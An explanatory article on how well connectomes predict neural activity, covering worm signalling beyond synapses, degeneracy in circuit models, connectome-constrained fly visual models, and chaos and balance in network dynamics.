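The fly model uses a neuron's transmitter to determine whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. This rule can fail in the worm. Its neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which the fly model always treats as excitatory. But SAAD contacts OLL, a neuron with a receptor that responds to acetylcholine by letting chloride through the membrane. Chloride usually holds a neuron's voltage down, so SAAD should inhibit OLL, and Randi and colleagues observed this inhibition.

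A single connection can also be both excitatory and inhibitory. AFD, a neuron that senses temperature, can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but its overall effect is excitatory because it also releases neuropeptides. Morrison and Young note that many connections in the circuit for crawling combine excitatory and inhibitory receptors. The net effect then depends on the balance between them, which the receiving neuron can shift by making more of one receptor. If it doesn't make enough of either, the synapse has no effect, even though it still appears in the wiring diagram.

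Modellers deal with this in different ways. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the usual convention, which treats 26 neurons that release GABA as inhibitory and all the others as excitatory, and adds that the signs still lack confirmation by direct electrical measurement. Morrison and Young instead took the locations of the synapses from the connectome and estimated their signs and strengths from 22 recordings of brain activity.

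Gap junctions have no fixed sign at all. The current that flows through one into neuron 1 is

I = g·(V₂ − V₁)

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages of the two neurons and g is the conductance of the junction, meaning how easily current passes. If neuron 2 has the higher voltage, it pulls neuron 1 up, and if it has the lower voltage, it pulls neuron 1 down. The same junction can therefore excite a cell at one moment and inhibit it at the next. The worm's connectome shows 514 pairs of neurons with gap junctions and how many each pair has, but not their conductance.

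Leaving out gap junctions could matter a lot. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in September 2026, reports a simulation of the worm's 279 connected neurons in which activating single cells made groups of others respond together. These groups largely matched the pattern of gap junctions. Maps of the fly's wiring lack gap junctions, even though its escape pathway relies on one.

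### Signals that don't use the wires

Neurons package neuropeptides in containers called dense-core vesicles and can release them away from any synapse, which is called extrasynaptic signalling. The peptides then spread through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron that is close enough and has a matching receptor, even if it doesn't touch the neuron that released them.

The neuron RID is a good example because it has only a few weak synapses onto other cells. The simulation based on anatomy predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, wouldn't respond to RID, but in Randi and colleagues' experiment they responded strongly. All three have receptors for peptides that RID produces. Their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants, which lack UNC-31, a protein that helps dense-core vesicles release their contents. The mutants' ordinary synapses should still work.

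A search through the whole atlas found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in worms with UNC-31 and reliably unconnected in the mutants. They make up 4 percent of the 1,310 functional connections, but the real share is probably larger, because the search misses any pair that communicates through both peptides and synapses. Signals in these 53 pairs were about as fast as those in other connected pairs. Neuropeptides seem to activate other neurons here within seconds or less, although biologists usually think of them as slowly changing how neurons respond.

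In 2023, other researchers published the neuropeptide connectome, a map of where such signals could travel. They combined data on which neurons make each peptide, which neurons make each receptor, and which peptides activate which receptors. OpenWorm, which plans to add the map to its model, counts 31,479 interactions in it. By comparison, chemical synapses link 2,194 pairs of neurons in the wiring diagram, counting each direction separately. William Schafer, one of the researchers, says in UKRI's *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed* that the structure of the peptide network suggests it may process information differently from the synaptic network.

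Like the wiring diagram, the neuropeptide connectome shows which signals are possible but not which ones occur. A matching peptide and receptor do nothing if the sender never releases enough peptide to reach the receiver. Still, the peptide map agrees in places with the evidence from the 53 pairs. It ranks a neuron type called AVD among the 25 most connected, and AVD also appears often in those pairs.

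It isn't clear how far this result extends to other animals. An adult worm is about a millimetre long, so a peptide doesn't have far to travel. Randi and colleagues suspect that in larger brains peptides act more slowly, more weakly or over a smaller part of the brain.

### One circuit with several functions

Because of neuromodulators, even a complete list of connection strengths and signs would be correct only for the chemical state in which it was measured. Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued in 2013 that neuromodulators let a circuit with fixed wiring perform several functions. Haspel and colleagues quote Bargmann and Marder's warning that a wiring diagram alone doesn't reveal "the dynamics of even two neurons".

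A neuromodulator can change what a circuit does without changing its connections, as the two-cell circuit with mutual inhibition shows. With the inhibition *a* at 2 and τ/T at 0.1, the cells take turns firing as long as *b*, which sets how strongly they tire, is greater than 1. If a neuromodulator lowered *b* from 2 to 0.5, the rhythm would stop, and one cell would keep firing and hold the other silent. Marder found this kind of flexibility in a real nervous system, the crab's stomach circuit, where neuromodulators determine which of many possible circuits the same wiring forms.

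In worms, a neuron's role can depend on what the animal is doing. Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded activity across the brain in moving worms and found that certain neurons change how they represent behaviour when the animal's state changes (*Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, 2023). In a related experiment, Steven Flavell's laboratory followed more than 100 neurons while worms steered towards or away from odours, and found that the neuromodulator tyramine coordinates the sequence of brain activity that leads from the smell to the movement (Neuroscience News, *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*).

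Randi and colleagues' atlas averages over such states, because a worm's state can change within a 40-minute recording and nobody controlled it. A worm can even learn during a single trial of about a minute. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* therefore argues that averaged maps are useful for understanding the general role of a group of neurons but can't explain how behaviour changes over seconds to minutes.

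### Differences between identical worms

The atlas also averages over individuals. Wiring differs somewhat even among genetically identical worms. *Neural Interactome* reports that more than 75 percent of connections recur from worm to worm, so almost a quarter may not. Weak connections seem the least likely to recur. For example, the shortest wired routes from RID to URX, ADL and AWB all depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

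Randi and colleagues also found that when they activated the same neuron repeatedly, a given partner's response varied in size and timing, and sometimes in sign. Some of this variation occurred within one animal and some between animals. They suspect that internal state, recent experience and differences in wiring all contribute, but the experiment couldn't separate these causes.

This variation complicates building a model of "the" worm. The wiring comes from a few dead animals, the gene activity from others, and the responses from 113 more. If a signal excites a neuron in half of the worms and inhibits it equally in the other half, the average response is zero, which is wrong for every worm. More data would make the average more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. A modeller would need to measure the wiring, gene activity and neural responses in the same worm, or find out which differences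 don't matter.

### Different groups, same wires

The wiring and signalling maps might still agree on the larger organisation of the brain, even if individual connections don't match. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024), Dvali, Seguin and colleagues tested this for the 188 neurons of the head. The wiring map has 3,250 connections between these neurons, counting any connection with at least one synapse in any of the four mapped worms. The signalling map has 1,151. They sorted the neurons in each map into groups with similar patterns of connections.

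The wiring map split into 20 groups and the signalling map into 6. Dvali and colleagues used a score to compare the two groupings, where 1 means they are identical and around 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. The score was 0.105. The different numbers of groups didn't explain the low score, which fell to 0.002 when they forced both maps into 6 groups and to 0.014 with 20 groups each.

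Only the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's throat, form a group of their own in both maps, probably because just two synaptic connections link them to the rest of the nervous system. The maps also have mostly different hubs, the best-connected neurons that also connect heavily with each other. Only AVEL and AVER, a left-right pair involved in backward crawling, are hubs in both. A neuron's prominence in the wiring diagram is therefore a poor guide to its influence.

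It would be easy to conclude that the wiring hardly matters, but another study from the same laboratory points the other way. Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues posted *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* in November 2024. They fitted a linear model to the recordings from the atlas and allowed one neuron to affect another directly only if the connectome shows a synapse between them. In its simplest form, such a model is

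x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + input + noise

The list x(t) contains the activity of every neuron at time t. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron j on neuron i one time step later, and it must be zero if no synapse connects them.

Creamer and colleagues activated neurons in the model and compared the responses with those in worms they hadn't used to fit it. The model's predictions matched the worms' responses 92 percent as well as responses from different groups of worms matched each other. If the responses in two groups had a correlation of 0.5, for instance, the model's correlation would be 0.46, so the figure doesn't mean the model was 92 percent accurate. It is still a very good result, since no model can be expected to match worms much better than worms match each other. When the researchers left neurons out of the recordings, the model also predicted their activity from that of the others.

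The real wiring was important for this success. The model did much worse when it had the same number of connections in shuffled positions. Adding connections that the worm doesn't have didn't improve the model, and according to The Transmitter, a model with no restrictions on its wiring performed poorly.

The equation helps to explain how this can be true when the two maps look so different. If somebody briefly activates neuron j, the matrix A gives the responses after one time step and A² gives them after two. The two-step effect on neuron i is

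(A²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ·Aₖⱼ

which adds up the routes through every possible neuron k in between. Suppose j excites k with a strength of 0.5 and k excites i with a strength of 0.5. Then i responds with a strength of 0.25, even though it has no connection with j. If a second route of the same length has strengths of 0.5 and −0.5, the two cancel and i doesn't respond at all. Routes like these can produce responses between unconnected neurons and hide the effect of real connections. The groups and hubs in the signalling map can then differ from those in the wiring map even if every signal travels along the wires.

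Randi and colleagues had also fitted connection strengths to the real wiring, with poor results. The fitting method probably explains much of the difference between their results and those of Creamer and colleagues. According to the atlas preprint, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), Randi's team calculated the strengths as if the network were linear and had settled into a steady state, then used them in a nonlinear simulation with assumed timing. Creamer and colleagues instead fitted the same model they used to make predictions. The two studies also scored their models differently, so R² and the 92 percent aren't directly comparable.

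A good fit doesn't prove that signals take the routes in the model. No neuron is more than four steps from any other, according to the same preprint, so the fitted model could represent a peptide signal as a chain of synapses. Shuffled networks probably have many short routes too, and they did much worse, so short routes alone can't explain the result. But they could hide a modest amount of peptide signalling. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that people can't tell where the causality in the model comes from, and suggested testing it on a part of the connectome that biologists already understand well. Creamer thinks signals outside the wires may be a small part of the total but still very important for particular connections.

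The model is also linear, so it can't settle into one of two lasting states as the two-cell circuit does at *a* = 3.5, where whichever cell gets ahead silences the other. A crawling worm has to make this kind of choice whenever it switches between forward and backward movement. The model may still work well for brief activations of single neurons in a worm that is held still.

Both studies make sense if the wiring determines which neurons can directly influence each other but not how strongly. The modellers had to learn the strengths by activating neurons in living worms, which could be done on a much larger scale. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one setup running continuously could test about 50,000 worms a year, enough to measure all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. Fly modellers had no comparable data to fit. When Haspel and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody could yet record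 every neuron in a fly's brain and identify each one, or activate its cell types one after another during such a recording.

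## Why many different models fit the same data

Creamer and colleagues could fit their worm model to an atlas made by activating neurons one at a time. For most nervous systems, modellers have only recordings of undisturbed activity, and many different models can fit those equally well. Neuroscientists use the term degeneracy when many different sets of parameters produce the same observed activity or behaviour. This matters little for reproducing the recordings, but models that fit them equally well can predict completely different effects of silencing a neuron.

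### Two models of one cell

Take a model cell with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the output

y = max(0, w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ − 1)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the two connections, and the 1 is the cell's threshold. Suppose an experimenter records the cell only when both inputs equal 1, and measures an output of 3. Model A, with weights of 3 and 1, gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and so does Model B, with weights of 1 and 3.

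Silencing x₁ reduces the cell's output to 1 − 1 = 0 in Model A, which shuts the cell down, and to 3 − 1 = 2 in Model B, which is a loss of one third. The recording gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

More recordings don't help if the inputs always rise and fall together. When both inputs equal x, every pair of weights that adds up to 4 gives max(0, 4x − 1), so even a thousand recordings at different values of x would not distinguish the two models. In general, a cell with n inputs and a known threshold has n unknown weights, and each independent combination of inputs that makes it respond gives one equation for them. If 100 inputs only ever occur in 10 independent combinations, there are 90 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the recordings.

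A recording with only x₂ active would distinguish the models. An output of 2 would mean that w₂ is exactly 3. An output of 0 would mean only that w₂ is 1 or lower, because the cell outputs 0 for any input that doesn't exceed the threshold. Anatomy could also distinguish the models. If x₂ has three times as many synapses onto the cell as x₁, and strength is proportional to synapse count, only Model B fits.

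Networks fitted to real recordings can go wrong in the same way. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares a generic recurrent network with one built under biological constraints. The generic network matched new recordings of undisturbed activity more closely, but it matched less closely when experimenters perturbed the cortex with light. Anyone who chose the network that better fit undisturbed activity would have picked the worse one for predicting an intervention.

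In *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation*, Saini and Narayanan (2025) found similar disagreements among models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain that turns similar inputs into more distinct outputs. They generated 20,000 networks that differed only in the strengths of their synapses, and 47 of them did this well. When they deleted one type of interneuron at a time from these 47, the same deletion had very different effects in different networks. They think this could explain why experiments on these interneurons have given conflicting results.

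### Twenty million stomach circuits

The best-known search for degenerate circuits concerns the pyloric rhythm, a firing pattern in the circuit that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Three groups of neurons, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts in that order, and in lobsters the cycle repeats about every 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with three model cells, one for each group, and seven inhibitory synapses between them. The PD cell also represents the pacemaker neuron.

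Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, ranging from zero to strong enough to almost fix the receiving cell's voltage. There were also five versions of the PD cell, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like the real neurons when isolated. Combining the 135,000 possible sets of synapses with the 150 possible sets of cells gave 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating and classifying them all took several months.

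About 20 percent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and required a circuit to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15. Of all the circuits, 452,516 passed, or 2.2 percent.

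The rhythm rules out almost 98 percent of the candidate circuits, but those that remain have little in common. They include all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses take every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception is the synapse from LP to PY, which is stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1 percent of the successful circuits. This synapse is also weak in the animal, so a modeller could have correctly inferred its weakness from the rhythm alone.

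Requiring a closer match to the data did not narrow the parameters much. Prinz and colleagues picked a successful circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and kept only the circuits within 10 percent of it on all 15 features. Among the 633 that remained, the strengths of most synapses still covered the full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a different set of pyloric models, all with the same order of bursts and similar timing, in which 7 of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 percent of their allowed range.

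The number of acceptable models depends on how strict the test is. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a search for the smallest group of neurons that could stand in for a larger connectome-based model. With an error tolerance of 0.05, only one of the groups it found met the test, but with a tolerance of 0.10, at least three did.

Prinz and colleagues also show five circuits that have the same strengths at all seven synapses and differ only in their cells. One produces the bursts in the right order. In the others, PD and PY are silent, the bursts are irregular, PY skips every second cycle, or PY fires before LP. A connectome would therefore not be enough to predict the rhythm, even if it included the exact strength of every synapse.

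In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether a database of models is the right way to find out how much real circuits vary. Their objection is fair, because a circuit that works in a computer may never occur in a lobster. But even if every lobster had identical synapses, a modeller couldn't tell from the rhythm alone which of the 452,516 settings they all shared.

### Why an average cell can fail

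If activity doesn't reveal a cell's properties, experimenters can measure them directly. They often have to measure different ion channels in different cells, because the effects of many channel-blocking drugs can't be fully reversed (Saska and Nowotny, 2016, in *25th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*). The modeller then averages each measurement across cells and combines the averages into one model cell.

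Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* how averaging measurements can produce a misleading model. They measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron of 22 crabs, and each conductance varied three- to fourfold between animals. To see how such variation affects an average, they built 2,000 model neurons, each with random values for five conductances. They treated the 164 models that fired bursts of exactly one spike as if they were repeated measurements of one type of cell. A model built with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

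A cell can fire a second spike in a burst only if it has enough sodium conductance to produce the spike and enough of one kind of potassium conductance to bring the voltage back down beforehand. A cell short of either fires a single spike. On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike cells form an L along the two axes, and their average lies between the arms, where both conductances are fairly large.

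For example, one cell that fires a single spike per burst has a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and another has 50 and 100. The averages are 225 and 60. Golowasch and colleagues show a cell with almost exactly these values, though its other conductances differ, and it fires more than one spike per burst.

Searching near the average doesn't work well either. Of 500 further models drawn from within one standard deviation of the average, allowing for correlations between the conductances, only 28 percent fired single spikes. Averaging did work for the cells with two or more spikes per burst, but means and standard deviations aren't enough to tell when it will work. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several conductances together in the same cell, which is technically difficult.

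This is also a reason to be careful with the fly-brain model of Shiu and colleagues. Each of its borrowed values may be reasonable on its own, even if no real neuron has that combination.

### What a few recordings add to the wiring

A connectome removes some of the freedom that lets different models fit the same data. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar develop a theory of how much freedom is left. They use two simulated networks, a teacher that stands in for the brain and a student that stands in for a modeller's copy of it. Both have the same connections, but the student lacks the teacher's single-neuron parameters, such as each cell's gain (how steeply its output rises with its input) and bias (a constant push up or down). They adjust the student until it matches the activity of some of the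 teacher's neurons, then check whether it also matches the others.

A common way to write a network of this kind is

τ·xᵢ′ = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ·rⱼ

rⱼ = gⱼ·φ(xⱼ + bⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the internal state of neuron i, rⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i, and φ is a fixed curve. gⱼ and bⱼ are the gain and bias of neuron j. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connection strengths but only 2,000 gains and biases, so knowing the connection strengths reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of up to 500.

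The remaining unknowns can still cause degeneracy. Beiran, in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, says that the connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of networks performing a specific task. A student network can have the teacher's wiring and perform the task, yet have different activity. But *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) notes that in models of this type, some single-neuron settings strongly shape the activity while others barely change it.

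Recordings from a small number of neurons can remove the ambiguity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested this on several teacher networks, including two with wiring from real fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks the adult's heading. After being fitted to a few recorded neurons, the student networks predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance. Students without the connectome failed. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent patterns needed to describe it across the whole network), not on the number of neurons.

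An idealised heading circuit makes it easier to see why size matters so little. Suppose the neurons form a ring, and each fires most when the fly faces that neuron's preferred direction θᵢ:

rᵢ = c + A·cos(θ − θᵢ) = c + A·cos θ·cos θᵢ + A·sin θ·sin θᵢ

The fly's heading is θ, and c and A are constants. Every neuron's rate is a mixture of the same two changing quantities, cos θ and sin θ. If we know the constants and the preferred directions, we can get cos θ from a neuron that prefers 0° and sin θ from one that prefers 90°. From those two recordings, we can calculate the rates of all the other neurons, whether the ring has 16 or 16,000.

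The choice of neurons also matters. After recording the neuron at 0°, recording the one at 180° would only give us cos θ again, so we still couldn't tell whether the fly was facing 60° to the left or 60° to the right. Real circuits are less tidy, so experimenters can't choose neurons by their position on a ring. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory lets them estimate which neurons' recordings would most improve predictions of the network's activity, so they can record those first.

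*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) gives another example of how much knowing the wiring can help, using a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit is known. A model fitted without the wiring largely missed the influence of one group of neurons on another, and compensated with false feedback within the receiving group. When the researchers supplied a list of which connections exist between the groups, but not their strengths, the new model recovered the connections' signs and the pattern of their strengths. They then pushed each model into an extreme state and let it recover. The model with the wiring closely followed the true circuit, while the other produced spurious oscillations.

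These tests are easier than the real problem because the teacher is itself a simple model and the student obeys the same kind of equation. A fly neuron may also respond to peptides or pass current through gap junctions, and adjusting the gains and biases of a student that lacks these mechanisms can't correct for their absence. Even a nearly perfect fit isn't always enough. In *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, Yu and Huang (2025) found that tiny errors in the connection strengths ruin long-term predictions when a network is chaotic. Still, the worm model of Creamer and colleagues predicted the activity of neurons left out of the recordings, which suggests that the approach can work in a living animal.

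### The fly's motion detectors

This approach has worked best in the fly's visual system. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a model that predicted how individual types of neuron respond to images without being fitted to any neural recordings. *FlyHack* (2026) still calls it the most developed connectome-constrained model of vision.

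The model covers 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Like many of the real neurons, the model's neurons don't spike. Their voltage leaks toward rest, and they pass on a signal only when their voltage is above a threshold. The strength of a connection is its synapse count times a scale factor, which is the same for all connections between the same two cell types. Data on transmitters and receptors determine whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

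All neurons of a type also share a time constant and a resting voltage. This is reasonable because the same small circuit repeats across hundreds of columns in the fly's eye, each covering a different part of the scene. The whole network therefore has only 734 unknown numbers. Without the connectome, Lappalainen and colleagues would have had to estimate more than a million.

They chose these numbers by training the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in an image. They fed video from the animated film *Sintel* into the model's light-sensing cells, and a second, smaller network estimated the motion from the neurons' activity. The second network received only one moment of activity at a time, so the fly circuit had to detect the motion. Training adjusted all the unknowns to reduce the error in the estimates.

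Because many settings might work, Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models and compared the ten best with results from 26 experimental studies. Experimenters already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly identified two groups of motion detectors: T4, which responds to moving bright edges, and T5, which responds to moving dark edges. The nine main types of neuron that send signals to T4 and T5 didn't detect the direction of motion in the models, just as they don't in the fly.

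Lappalainen and colleagues then tried leaving out some of the information:

| What the models had | Brightening or darkening | Whether a cell detects direction | Which direction it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, signs and training | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring and signs, random cell properties | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Connections and signs but no synapse counts, with training | Good | Good | Poor |
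| Only which cell types connect, with training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The 32 correct answers are therefore weaker evidence for the training than they seem, since models with random cell properties also predicted this preference well. Training did matter for direction, which the models predicted well only when they had both detailed wiring and training on the task.

The cell with two inputs helps explain why a task is useful. Suppose its task requires it to stay silent when only x₁ is active. Then w₁ can't be more than 1, which rules out Model A. A task adds requirements for situations that the recordings don't cover, and a film contains many situations.

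Sparse wiring helps because each missing connection is a weight we know to be zero. If the connectome showed no synapse from x₁, then w₁ would be 0 and w₂ would have to be 4. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network as a brain, copied its connections but not their strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. When 10 percent of possible connections existed, a typical neuron's activity in the copy had a correlation of 0.85 with its activity in the original. When 80 percent existed, the correlation was 0.38. If the copy also had rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly model falls between these two cases, because synapse counts give relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not absolute ones. The artificial networks had no loops, so these results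 don't show that sparse wiring is enough in a recurrent network.

Even in the fly model, the wiring and the task together left some degeneracy. T4c, a subtype of T4, detects upward motion in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups, which disagreed about this cell:

| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
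| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The models that got the direction backwards had the same wiring as the correct ones and had learned the same task, with an error only 0.4 percent higher. In the backwards models, Mi4 and Mi9, two types of neuron that inhibit T4, had swapped roles, so the one that should respond to brightening responded to darkening and vice versa.

One measurement is enough to choose among these models. If we keep only those in which T4c prefers upward motion, the responses of Mi4 and Mi9 are also correct. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory predicts this, because it shows that recording one well-chosen neuron can reveal what several others do. Task error alone is a less reliable guide. Models that did better at the task tended to have more realistic direction tuning, but the correlation was 0.60, which accounts for only about a third of the variation.

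The motion pathways are also unusually well suited to this method. Their wiring repeats, and experimenters had studied them long enough that modellers could choose a sensible task and check the model's predictions. The model leaves out gap junctions and neuromodulators, and detecting motion is only one of many things the fly's visual system does. Its results are therefore very good evidence that wiring can predict neural activity when the task is known, but weaker evidence about circuits whose purpose is unclear.

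### When nobody knows the task

For much of the brain, nobody can specify a task as precisely as estimating optic flow. Lappalainen and colleagues suggest fitting such models directly to recordings or behaviour instead. Recordings are probably the better choice where available, since behaviour usually depends on many neurons and may reveal little about any one of them. It would make sense to record first from the neurons that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's method ranks highest.

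A model of a circuit should meet some requirements whatever the circuit does. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (2017), Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues applied two of them to a model of the visual areas of macaque cortex. They required that no group of neurons be almost silent and that activity not jump to unrealistically high rates. Their first version failed because many cells in the deeper layers hardly fired, and increasing those cells' input by a few percent sent the network into runaway activity. They worked out mathematically which connections caused the problem and changed them slightly, within the uncertainty of the anatomical data. The network then had realistic activity in each layer and area. Many other models could presumably meet the same two requirements, so this method is more useful for ruling out bad models than for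 finding the right one.

Modellers can also keep all the models that fit instead of choosing one, as Lappalainen and colleagues did. There is more reason to trust a prediction when the models agree on it, although they could all share the same mistake. If their predictions differ, an experiment can rule some of the models out. For the two models of one cell, doubling both inputs would not help, since both predict an output of 7, but silencing x₁ would show which model is wrong.

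## How feedback turns small differences into large ones

Suppose a modeller has the correct model of a nervous system and knows each connection strength, threshold and time constant to within one part in a million. The model's predictions will be right for a while, but how long depends on the network's thresholds and loops. These make it hard to work out the joint effect of several changes, and they can also make small errors grow.

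### Effects that do not add

In the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, a silent cell fires if 162 excitatory synapses are active at once. If three neurons that always fire together each have 100 synapses onto the same cell, silencing any one of them leaves 200 active synapses, so the cell still fires. An experimenter who silenced the three one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, but silencing any two leaves only 100 active synapses, too few to make the cell fire.

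Loops can also turn small differences into large ones across a whole network. In the smell system of Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly, a loop keeps firing after the input that started it has gone. When they silenced three types of neuron in that system together, 25 percent of the Kenyon cells stayed active. Adding up the effects of silencing each type alone gave a prediction of 46 percent.

This makes experiments much less informative than they would be if effects added. Silencing each of the worm's 302 neurons alone takes 302 experiments. But there are also 45,451 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, and in principle silencing any of these combinations could have an effect that the single-neuron experiments didn't predict.

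Loops can also make a small difference grow. In the two-cell circuit with the inhibition *a* at 3.5, if both cells start equally tired, a lead of one part in a million decides which one silences the other. This circuit is still easy to predict from most starting states, because such a small difference changes the outcome only when the cells are nearly tied, whereas in a chaotic network it can change the later activity from almost any state.

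### A random network that cannot stay silent

The standard example of chaos in a neural network comes from a 1988 paper by Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, which *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) credits with a lasting influence on the field. Their network has N neurons and obeys a simpler form of the equation for Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's networks, without the gains and biases:

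xᵢ′ = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ·φ(xⱼ)

The first term makes a neuron's state xᵢ decay toward zero. The curve φ is usually the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly equal to x when x is small and levels off at 1 and −1. Time is in units of the neuron's time constant. Each weight Jᵢⱼ is an independent random number with mean zero and variance g²/N, so g sets the overall strength of the connections.

Silence, with every x at zero, is always a possible state. To test whether silence lasts, we can give the neurons a little activity and see whether that activity dies away. Each neuron adds up N inputs, each about g/√N times the typical activity. Because the inputs have random signs, their sum is about √N times as large as one input, rather than N times, so it is about g times the typical activity. The connections therefore feed back about g times the existing activity, while the leak removes activity at a rate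 of 1.

The exact argument uses the eigenvalues of J, the factors by which J multiplies certain patterns of activity. In a large random network, they fill a disc of radius g in the complex plane, so the largest real part is g. The leak subtracts 1, so the fastest-growing pattern grows at a rate of g − 1 per time constant. Over 50 time constants, a sufficiently small disturbance shrinks to less than 1 percent of its size at g = 0.9 but grows almost 150-fold at g = 1.1. No single connection causes this change, since a typical weight is only about 0.03 in a network of 1,000 neurons with g = 1.

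Above g = 1, the activity can't grow forever, because φ levels off. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018) gives the full derivation and shows that fixed patterns and regular cycles are both unstable in a large network. The activity keeps fluctuating without repeating, and each neuron's state gradually loses any relation to its own past.

They also calculate what happens to two copies of the network that start almost alike. While the difference d between them is small, it grows on average as

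d(t) ≈ d(0)·e^(λt)

The network is chaotic if λ, its largest Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Chaos differs from noise because nothing in the equations is random once the weights are drawn, so two copies that start in exactly the same state stay identical.

Just above g = 1, λ is about (g − 1)²/2. At g = 1.1, λ is about 0.005, so an error takes about 139 time constants to double, or 1.4 seconds if the time constant is 10 ms. A network can therefore be chaotic and still predictable for some time. For very strong connections, λ rises in proportion to the logarithm of g.

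Loops alone don't produce chaos. Crisanti and Sompolinsky point out that if every connection has the same strength in both directions, the network always settles into a steady state, however strong the connections are.

Some properties of the chaotic network are easy to predict. When N is large, the size of the fluctuations, the time over which a neuron's state stays correlated with its past, and λ all depend on g but not on the particular random weights. Just above g = 1, the average of x² is about g − 1, and the correlation lasts about √3/(g − 1) time constants. Two networks with the same g but different random weights would therefore have the same averages, even though nearly every neuron would be in a different state at nearly every moment.

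### Irregular spikes with predictable averages

The neurons in this model don't spike, and each one excites some of its partners and inhibits others. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's 1996 theory of balanced networks is closer to real cortex, with separate groups of excitatory and inhibitory cells. It explains why cortical neurons fire so irregularly, even though random variation across each neuron's many inputs should average out.

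Suppose that a cell receives on average 100 excitatory and 100 inhibitory spikes within the short time that each spike's effect lasts, and that each spike moves the cell's voltage by a tenth of the distance to threshold. Excitation alone would push the voltage ten times that distance. If inhibition cancels this on average, only the chance difference between the two counts remains. For independent inputs, this difference is typically √200, or about 14 spikes, which is enough to move the voltage 1.4 times the distance to threshold. The cell therefore fires at irregular moments, whenever excitation happens to get far enough ahead of inhibition.

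The cancellation doesn't need careful tuning. Let m be the rate of the input from outside, and r_E and r_I the average rates of the excitatory and inhibitory cells. With some convenient strengths, the average inputs to the two kinds of cell are

excitatory cells: √K·(m + r_E − 2·r_I)

inhibitory cells: √K·(0.5·m + r_E − 1.5·r_I)

where K is the number of inputs from each group, 100 in this example. Because √K is large, even a small positive value in brackets makes the cells fire very fast, and a small negative one silences them. When the excitatory cells fire too much, they also excite the inhibitory cells, which hold them back. Both brackets therefore end up close to zero. Solving the two equations gives r_E = r_I = m, so doubling the outside input doubles both rates.

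A modeller could calculate these rates without being able to predict individual spikes. An error in a connection strength would make the calculated rates wrong, but the resulting error would not grow over time. If the true value of the 2 in the first equation is 2.02, the real rates are about 6 percent lower than calculated for the excitatory cells and 4 percent lower for the inhibitory ones, and these differences will be the same a minute later.

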